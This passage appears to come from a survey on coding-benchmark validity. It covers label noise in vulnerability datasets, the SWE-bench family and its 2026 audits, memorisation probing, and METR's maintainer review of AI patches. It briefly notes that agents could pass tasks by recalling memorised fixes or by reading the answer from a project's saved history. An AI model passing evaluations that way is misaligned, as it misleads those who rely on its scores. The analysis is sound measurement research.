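Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to have cleaner labels. They pooled security fixes from Big-Vul, DiverseVul and two similar datasets, but left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it met one of three conditions:

- it was the only function that the commit changed;
- the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database named the function;
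- the entry named the file, and the commit changed no other function in it.

In the invented example above, `read_row` would keep its label if the database entry named it. Otherwise, PrimeVul would probably exclude the whole commit. These conditions exclude many flaws whose repair involved several functions, so PrimeVul has more accurate labels than Big-Vul but is perhaps less typical of real flaws. In hand-checked samples, 86% of labels based on a single changed function were correct, compared with 92% of those based on database entries.

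The team also removed functions that were identical apart from spacing. They put the oldest commits in the training set and the newest in the test set, and never split a commit between the two. Big-Vul's usual split is random, so a detector can be trained on one function from a commit and tested on another from the same commit.

The team then trained and tested five models, including StarCoder2, which has 7 billion parameters:

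| StarCoder2 trained on | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 68.3 |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 3.1 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1 |

The other four models followed the same pattern. The fall from 68 to 3 is the best-known result, but part of it comes from testing a model on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Training on PrimeVul recovers 15 of the 65 points, leaving a gap of 50.

### How much was label noise and how much was duplication

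Ding and colleagues changed the labels, duplicates and split together, so their results can't show how much each contributed to the gap. But their figures give an upper limit on the effect of exact copies. They found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul's test set also appeared in its training set. If StarCoder2 got all of these right only because it had already seen them, removing them would lower its F1 from 68 to between 62 and 65, depending on its recall.

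Even this may overstate the effect of near-copies. When Croft and colleagues removed test functions with near-copies in the training set, the score of another detector, LineVul, on Big-Vul fell only from 0.830 to 0.829, where 1 is a perfect score.

Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, making up 2.7% of the test set, compared with about 5.8% of Big-Vul. This lowers F1 even for an equally good detector, just as rarer errors lowered precision in proofreading. A rough calculation from StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 on Big-Vul suggests that the lower share of vulnerable functions alone would reduce its F1 from 68 to about 56. This effect partly overlaps with that of label noise, since removing false "vulnerable" labels is one reason the share is lower.

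The best evidence on label noise came two years later, when Zhang and Chen used an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, to check every "vulnerable" label in three datasets. For each function, the agent rebuilt the program as it was before and after the fix, ran both versions, and looked for evidence that the labelled function was at fault.

| Dataset | Labels checked | Confirmed | Rejected | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
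| Big-Vul | 10,900 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

The audit cost about $60,000, or less than $2 per label. Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without knowing what it had decided, and supported at least 90% of them in every group. The agent agreed with Risse and colleagues about as well as they agreed with Croft and colleagues, with a kappa of 0.55 in both cases. But it was more lenient than Risse and colleagues, because it confirmed a label if it found any real defect in the function, even one unrelated to the reported flaw.

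Zhang and Chen then scored the detectors, without retraining them, against the corrected labels. On Big-Vul, CodeT5's F1 fell from 88 to 61 because its precision fell from 94% to 48%, while its recall stayed at 83%. When they left the relabelled functions out of the test instead of counting them as safe, its F1 was 82. The wrong labels therefore account for about 21 of the 27 points lost, and other changes to the test set account for the rest. By the same comparison, wrong labels account for 19 of the 26 points LineVul lost. The three other detectors each lost between 4 and 11 points overall.

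These figures come from detectors other than StarCoder2, so they can't be subtracted directly from its 50-point gap. They suggest that for some detectors, label noise inflated Big-Vul scores several times more than exact copies did. Much of the gap remains unexplained, and switching from a random split to a split by date probably accounts for some of it.

### What a single function can't show

Low scores on PrimeVul don't reliably measure ability either. Risse and colleagues examined the 151 functions in their samples that were actually vulnerable and concluded that none could be identified as vulnerable from its own code alone. One function, for example, divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. The program crashes if that number is zero, but the rest of the code might always rule out zero, and a detector that sees only this function can't tell.

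A high score on such a test must therefore come partly from something other than finding flaws. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared in a function, ignoring the order of the code, and it performed about as well as leading detectors. Correcting the labels would not fix this failure of construct validity.

The problem affected many studies. Of 81 papers on the subject in leading journals and conferences between 2020 and 2024, 88% had detectors classify one function at a time. Two-thirds used Big-Vul, Devign or a similar dataset called ReVeal.

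### Newer datasets

*Data and Context Matter* (2025) still describes Devign as having relatively high label quality. PrimeVul remains in use, often as pairs of functions from before and after a fix. Guessing would label half of these functions correctly. *Reva* (2026) reports 66.2% in cross-validation for a detector built on GLM-5.3-Flash, a much newer model than those Ding and colleagues tested. It's unclear how much higher any system could score without seeing more of the program.

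Other datasets now provide that context. JitVul, which *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) uses alongside PrimeVul, has 879 pairs and shows which functions call each other. *VulnGym* (2026) gives coding agents all the files in a project's repository. More context brings the task closer to a security reviewer's work, but a mined label can still be wrong. *VulContextBench* (2026) notes that vulnerability benchmarks generally use unaudited labels, and its makers verified the label for each of its cases.

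*SWE-Test* (2026) relies less on labels. Its 60 tasks, based on 16 real C and C++ programs, require agents to predict inputs that would reveal a flaw. Running the program can then show whether a prediction was right. Across seven set-ups of the coding agent Claude Code, the average pass rate was 19.3% without feedback on the agent's attempts and 36.4% with it.

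## SWE-bench: repository fixes turned into a coding test

Most coding benchmarks ask a model to write code and then run tests on it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set this pattern with HumanEval, which has 164 short problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Positions are counted from zero, so the answer for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 is 12. The team, mostly from OpenAI, wrote every problem by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of the new problems with one attempt at each.

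HumanEval's problems were written by hand, but once they were online, models could train on them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who compared models' performance on problems that closely resembled their training data with their performance on problems that didn't. The gaps were 32% to 62.5% on HumanEval and a similar benchmark. A later version, HumanEval+, had 80 times as many tests and showed that the original tests had also often overrated models, according to *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024).

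*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argued that existing benchmarks had become saturated. HumanEval's problems were also unlike a programmer's job, since most needed only a few lines of code and no knowledge of a larger program. SWE-bench therefore drew harder tasks from real software projects.

### How a merged fix becomes a task

On GitHub, each project keeps its code and history in a repository. Users report bugs or request features by opening an *issue*. A developer who wants to resolve the issue submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues turned these records into tasks in three stages:

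1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files.
3. They added each pull request's tests to the old code and ran them, then applied the fix and ran them again. They kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

This left 2,294 tasks, or about 2.5% of the pull requests. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch has to pass two groups of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, check whether the patch resolves the issue. The *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after the developer's fix, check whether the patch breaks anything else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but about 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass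 test.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from the algebra library SymPy. The issue reports that a function crashes when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The new test calls the function with this expression and checks that the result is right. Any correct repair will pass, even if it differs from the one the project merged.

Not every task is like this, because the benchmark judges all fixes with tests that developers wrote to check one particular fix.

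The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It worked from files selected by a keyword search, which often missed the ones that needed changing. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8%. By August 2024, the best coding agents had reached 20%. Some of this progress came from the software around the models. On an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based setup to 28.3% with a better one.

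### SWE-bench Verified: an annotated filter on natural data

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge how far its models could act without supervision, and suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. One of these came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether he was missing something. In a discussion that the model can't see, the developers decided to phase out the setting rather than make the function obey it, which is the obvious repair. The test checks for a warning about this change, worded exactly as the developers wrote it.

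To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and each rated two possible faults from 0 to 3: whether the issue left out necessary information, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the highest of the three ratings for each fault and discarded the task if either was 2 or higher.

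The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% for these and other problems, then chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. The tasks are still natural, since nobody rewrote an issue or repaired a test, but their selection depends on annotators' judgement.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of quick tasks, but that doesn't explain the whole increase, because scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. The two scores imply that GPT-4o passed about 8% of the discarded tasks. It may have passed some of those because of weak tests or memorized fixes, but others were probably sound tasks that the strict rule had removed, as OpenAI expected.

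The filter also left mostly small tasks. Reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. A high score on Verified is therefore better evidence that a model can make short repairs than that it can handle larger programming projects.

### The February 2026 audit

Verified became a standard measure of progress in AI coding, but the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months leading up to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

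The team selected 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of these tasks had material faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a capable engineer.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Roughly 49 had tests that required a particular implementation, 26 had tests for behaviour that the description never mentioned, and seven had other faults. The 16% is a minimum because nobody audited the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, some of which could have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

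One of the faulty tasks comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. If the code declares a variable `a` as text, the diagram should show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this created a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model could write a fix that produces correct diagrams with a differently named helper, but the test file would stop with an import error before checking them.

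The second example is a SymPy function that solves xⁿ = a mod p, which means finding numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is divisible by p, x = 0 is a solution, but according to the issue, the function omits it. The merged pull request fixed this and two other issues, and extended the function to composite values of p. Its tests cover all three issues, but the model is given only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

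Three reviewers had passed each of these tasks in 2024. In the later audit, more people checked each task, and they knew that a strong model had struggled with it. The auditors also chose from the tasks that a model had failed, where faults were most likely, which is why the faulty tasks they found made up 59% of the audited tasks but 16% of the whole benchmark.

The 82 faulty tasks weren't a firm barrier to higher scores. If no correct solution could pass them, the noise ceiling would be about 84%, and the slowdown near 80% could have been an effect of the benchmark. But Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 93.9% in April 2026, compared with 80.8% for the earlier Opus 4.6, according to the summary *Claude Mythos Preview*. That score leaves only about 30 failures, so even if all of them were on faulty tasks, the model must have passed more than 50 of the 82. A commenter on LessWrong's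 *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had thought that Verified levelled off well below 100% and hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible.

### Evidence of memorised fixes

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing results on older and newer tasks. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of issues from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones. With so few successes, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

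By 2026 there was direct evidence of contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the answers and could try different prompts over 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much task-specific detail the other models produced. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts.

All three models had memorised details of some fixes. One hint to GPT-5.2 was that a login function in Django, a web framework, shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model reproduced the condition the project had added, including a check for a missing password, which wasn't in the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the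 new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

Prior knowledge of a project can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A model without this knowledge could write an equally good fix and still fail the tests.

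OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and no longer showed meaningful improvement in software development. The examples prove that contamination occurred, but they don't fully support this conclusion, because OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added to its score.

Anthropic tried to estimate the effect for Mythos Preview. A version of Claude gave each patch a probability of being memorised, according to the notes headed *SWE-bench*. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Mythos Preview kept its lead over earlier models whether Anthropic removed only the most suspicious patches or many more. This is good evidence that copying is not the main cause of its lead. But the method would probably miss a model that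 remembered only a function's name and wrote the rest of the code itself, and some of the unfair tests require remembering only the name.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Scale AI built this benchmark from 1,865 tasks in 41 repositories. It has a public set of 731 tasks, a hidden set of 858, and a commercial set of 276 from start-ups' private code.

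The tasks in Pro are larger than those in Verified, where 161 of the 500 need changes to only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded small edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

They also tried to prevent both problems that OpenAI later found in Verified. To reduce contamination, they took the public and hidden tasks only from projects with copyleft licences. These licences require anyone who distributes modified versions of the code to share the source on the same terms, which may deter companies from training on it. But the code is still on the web, and when OpenAI probed models for memorised content, it found some details from Pro, though fewer than from Verified, and no complete fixes.

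The commercial set offers stronger protection against contamination, and scores on it were much lower. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Private code may be harder to work with, so the gap isn't a measure of contamination.

To make the tests fairer, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the tests and the merged fix. They also listed the names of functions and classes that the tests expected, where necessary, which would have solved the problem with `get_annotation`. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad, like some in the SymPy task.

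These additions make the descriptions less natural. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a competing benchmark, cites a 6,008-character Pro description as an example of over-specified instructions. Programmers rarely receive requests with every function name already chosen. Pro therefore measures how well a model carries out a detailed specification in a real codebase, and gives less evidence about whether the model can work out what a user's complaint requires.

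The additions didn't make the tests fair enough either. In July 2026, OpenAI published another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

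In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them separate details that a model could reasonably infer from those it could only guess. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it.

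Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so any faults among them would raise the total. The engineers also knew each task was under suspicion when they first judged it, which may have made them stricter.

### How a model can score above the ceiling

The best model scored 80.3%, although OpenAI counted 30% of the tasks as broken. One reason a model can score above 70% is that the count includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. These tests don't lower the maximum possible score. Only the other faults, which are overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, can make a correct solution fail.

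| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other faults, which can block a correct solution | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Ceiling if those faults block every correct solution | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The two reviews differed mostly on low-coverage tests. Their estimates of the share of tasks that could block a correct solution were nearly the same, and both put the ceiling at about 76%.

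A score of 80.3%, or 587 passes, is still above this. Even if the model passed every other task, it must have passed at least 26 to 36 of the tasks with blocking faults. If it passed 90% of the others, which is more plausible, it must have passed about half of those with blocking faults.

It could have done so without remembering the fixes. A strict test rejects many correct solutions but rarely all of them, and a model that studies a project's conventions may choose the same function name as the developers. This is a real skill, although a programmer who chose another name would be just as good. A model could also remember the name, as apparently happened with `edit_only`. In some set-ups an agent could look up the answer, because the project's saved history contained the fix. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) changed Pro's official set-up to prevent this.

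A separate check by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, supports the same conclusion. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve took 30 random tasks from Pro, had ten set-ups attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge the results. Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Using these rates to correct a score of 80.3% gives a true success rate of (80.3 − 8.5) / (100 − 24 − 8.5), or 106%, which is impossible. The rates may be inaccurate, since they are based on only 30 tasks and a model's verdicts. The tests also probably reject a smaller share of correct solutions from the best model than from the ten set-ups on average, for the reasons above.

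The rise of 57 points also depends on the starting figure. Deng and colleagues report 43.6% as the best public score for models available in September 2025, with an agent limited to 50 turns. This is far above OpenAI's 23.3%, perhaps because the agents had different limits. The rise is 37 points if counted from 43.6%.

Mythos Preview provides a rough check on how much Pro exaggerates progress. It scored 77.8% on Pro, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that this put it about three months ahead of the trend in AI progress, compared with a month or two on many other high-quality benchmarks. The estimate is uncertain, and Mythos Preview may be unusually good at this kind of work. If memorisation explains the whole difference, it added only a month or two to the model's apparent lead. The models that set the trend may have memorised fixes too, so this is better evidence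 about Mythos Preview's lead than about the total rise in scores.

### Tests written for collaborators

OpenAI traced the faults in both benchmarks to the original purpose of the material. People write issues and pull requests to collaborate, often over a long exchange. An issue can be vague because a maintainer will ask for details. A pull request can include fixes for related problems because reviewers can see what it contains, and its tests can name a new function because the same pull request adds it. These practices are fine in a shared project, but a benchmark separates the issue from the discussion and the tests from the fix, and the pieces may not make sense alone.

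The copy editors' changes and security fixes in earlier sections had a similar limitation. They were good records of what somebody did but showed little about what else would have been acceptable. A test suite is usually more flexible than a reference sentence because it can accept code that looks very different from the merged fix. It loses this advantage when it tests details of that fix.

OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. HumanEval was also written for this purpose, but its tasks are much smaller. DeepSWE, for example, has 113 original tasks set in 91 active open-source repositories. According to Epoch AI, the task-writers never submit their solutions to the projects, so the fixes don't appear in the projects' public code. Hand-written graders check how the program behaves and don't require a specific implementation. By Datacurve's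 own count, the graders rejected 1.1% of correct solutions and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes in more detail how such graders can be checked before release. Practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects. The median request has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Each grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to the untouched code. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches that the grader must classify correctly. Valid alternatives to the reference solution help detect overly strict tests, and lazy and adversarial patches help detect weak ones.

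Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on this benchmark and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Pigott selected final tasks that were difficult for current models, a method that favoured questions with wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The control patches reduce this risk, but more than half of the tasks don't have them.

Tasks written for testing can have hidden faults too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, report that expert-written tasks often contain unstated assumptions and brittle grading that human annotation can't reliably catch. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* argues that no finite set of tests can guarantee that a program is correct, which applies equally to tests written for a benchmark and tests merged into a repository. It proposes using computer-checked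 proofs that a program meets a formal specification. These would prevent incorrect programs from being accepted only if the specification were right, and somebody would have to write one for each task.

### The case for keeping mined tasks

Tasks mined from repositories reflect what users complained about and what maintainers thought worth changing. Engineers who invent tasks have to guess what these would be, and may prefer requests that are interesting or easy to grade. A model could do well on their tasks and still struggle with the vague, tedious reports that are common in real projects.

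Most of the faults that OpenAI found are mismatches between the description and the tests, and the bugs themselves are still real. Replacing the test that imports `get_annotation` with one that checks the finished diagram could fix the Pylint task. Removing the tests for the two issues missing from the description, or adding those issues to it, could fix the SymPy task. These repairs would leave the original bugs and codebases unchanged.

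Senior SWE-Bench partly follows this approach. Its bug tasks come from real pull requests that took substantial investigation, and it gives models shorter, more natural instructions than Pro does. For new features, where solutions vary most, an AI agent follows expert-designed recipes to write tests that fit each submitted solution. This should reduce false rejections, but the agent can make mistakes and might treat two equally good solutions differently.

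Mined tasks are also easy to replace. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that their method could supply new tasks continually, letting developers test a model only on issues resolved after its training data ended. The same idea is used in later collections such as LiveCodeBench, which dates its coding problems, and SWE-MERA, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026) lists as a dynamic benchmark. Fresh tasks protect against memorised fixes better than a licence does, but they are less suitable for measuring progress over time because the difficulty may change from one collection to the next, as with releases of the Last Translation Benchmark.

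Fresh tasks would be just as likely to have unfair tests, so somebody would still have to check them. In 2024, OpenAI needed 5,097 individual reviews to produce 500 tasks, about ten for each task it kept, and at least 82 of the 500 were still faulty. Agents now reduce this work. In the Pro audit, the automated filter narrowed 731 tasks to 286 before any engineer looked at them, and the agent-assisted review found nearly as many blocking faults as the engineers did. A benchmark could combine a steady supply of recent issues with this kind of audit, though people would need to check a random sample of the tasks the agents approved.

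Without the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken, Pro would still have 482 mined tasks, almost five times as many as ExpertCrowd-SWE. At a score near 65%, the standard error would be about 2 points for 482 tasks and 5 points for 100, assuming the tasks are independent. But clustering reduces Pro's advantage, since its public tasks come from only 11 repositories, while ExpertCrowd-SWE's come from 87 projects.

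The audits give strong reason to check merged tests before using them as graders, but weaker reason to avoid real issues. Purpose-written tasks are probably better for comparing leading models, because their graders can be tested before release and most of the tasks can stay private. Real issues still better represent what programmers are asked to fix.

### The demand for an audit trail

OpenAI published the findings of the two 2026 audits but not the labels showing which tasks were faulty and why. Those labels would let others use the 482 remaining tasks. Ganhotra objects to the omission in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. In 2024, OpenAI had released its reviewers' annotations, so anyone could examine how it chose the tasks for Verified.

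Ganhotra proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A published score should come with information on:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require;
- what the makers did to detect or prevent leaks of the answers;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- the model's score on any cleaner subset.

He gives the example of an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on Verified in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't know that the model may have memorised some of the fixes, or that some tests had hidden requirements.

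AI companies already disclose part of this. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said its checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. These notes warn readers that a score may be too high but don't help them estimate by how much. A second score without the flagged tasks would be more useful, and the companies could calculate it from results they already have.

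Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. This is harder because publishing full tasks and solutions would let future models train on them. Pigott released only 24 of his 100 tasks for this reason. But a company could publish its error rates and review methods without revealing the tasks, or let an outside auditor inspect them.

Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the labels for a public benchmark such as Pro, because the tasks are already online and any detail that a correct solution must match should have been in the description. With a list of the faulty tasks and models' results on each one, anyone could recalculate old scores without running the models again. They could then see how much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% occurred on sound tasks rather than on tasks that a correct solution could fail.

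## Maintainer review and FrontierCode: is the fix good enough to merge?

Maintainers consider more than test results when deciding whether to merge a fix. They may send back a working patch because it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to maintain. SWE-bench omits this review and counts any patch that passes the tests as a success.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI patches written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and said whether they would merge them.

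### METR's blind reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from earlier benchmark runs of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). These included all 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests.

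The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood before each fix. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people and which from AI, although they may have recognized some by their style. METR also made the reviews a little easier on the AI by deleting leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

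METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study of the same question, had no such baseline. In that study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks.

### What the 68% says about maintainers' judgment

If maintainers were perfectly consistent over time, they would have accepted all 47 human patches. They requested changes to some, but that is not a final rejection. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they put about 85% of the patches at 80% or higher, so most of the requested changes were probably finishing touches.

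Maintainers can also disagree about more basic matters. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, a 2021 study of two open-source communities, describes a patch to the software framework Qt that one reviewer approved and another blocked because it didn't cover enough. The two reviewers argued for five days without agreeing, and the patch's author later abandoned it.

The 68% could therefore come from chance differences between reviewers, or from standards that have risen since the projects merged the patches. METR generally had one maintainer review each patch, so its results can't separate these explanations. A second maintainer could review the patches that the first one sent back, and should accept about 68% of them if the disagreement is pure chance, or send nearly all of them back again if standards have risen.

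### When dividing by 68% is justified

METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accept human patches that projects have already merged. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, which fairly reflects that they accept its patches half as often as the human ones.

Interpreting the 50% as the share of the model's patches that are good enough to merge requires stronger assumptions. By the earlier formula for a noisy grader, that share equals the merge rate divided by 0.68 only if maintainers reject 32% of good patches and accept no inadequate ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) uses the same kind of division for AI judges, assuming they raise no false alarms. But maintainers may accept some patches by mistake. If they accept 10% of the inadequate ones, a merge rate of 34% implies that 41% of the patches are good enough.

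The division also assumes that maintainers were wrong to send back 32% of the human patches. If those patches fall short of today's standards, the raw 34% is the better estimate. If maintainers sent them back partly by chance and partly because standards have risen, the best estimate is between 34% and 50%.

Finally, the adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally strict with good AI patches and good human ones. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a shared correction can fail if the judge is stricter on kinds of work that one agent produces more often. In METR's study, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches from their projects' history. If this made them more lenient with those patches, the baseline is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low.

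The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval is about 13 points either way, so a raw score of 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 62% after adjusting for the baseline. METR's published error bars leave out this uncertainty.

### How far merge rates fell below test scores

Merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores after the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had a merge rate of 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the result by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Based on these averages, the share is 42% with the adjustment and 61% without it.

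Uncertainty about the baseline can't explain the whole gap. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted 39% of merged human patches, well below the bottom of the 95% interval.

The table shows the size of the gap and its growth rate, with standard errors in brackets. A positive growth rate means test scores rose faster than merge rates.

| Comparison | Gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points a year |
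|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in all three projects, but the evidence that it grew is weak. Its growth is not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, which at its release wasn't the leading model on this benchmark, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year. The standard error was so large that this result is compatible with no growth or with growth much faster than 9.6 points a year. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

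Even if the gap did grow, the patches that passed the tests did not necessarily get worse. Test scores rose by about 35 points over the 15 months between the oldest and newest models. If the adjusted share of passing patches that maintainers accepted had been 58% throughout, merge rates would have risen by only 20 points. The gap would then have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR measured.

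METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. The sevenfold difference is a rough estimate because Verified has a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate.

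### Why maintainers sent patches back

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch that passed the tests: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality included long-winded code and failure to follow the project's standards.

A patch that passes the tests but doesn't fix the problem, or breaks something else, is a false acceptance. A rejection for poor quality doesn't mean the tests were wrong, because SWE-bench's tests only check whether the code works. Readers can reasonably ignore quality rejections if they want to know whether a model can repair a bug, but should count them if they want to know how many of its patches a project could use immediately.

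Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't properly fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 then had almost the same merge rate as 3.7 Sonnet, although many more of its patches worked and were rejected only for quality. A merge rate can therefore fail to reflect progress, because a working patch that needs tidying counts the same as one that doesn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

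Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems, and METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old, so the 24-point gap is a poor guide to current models.

### One patch in 27, and OpenAI's many faulty tests

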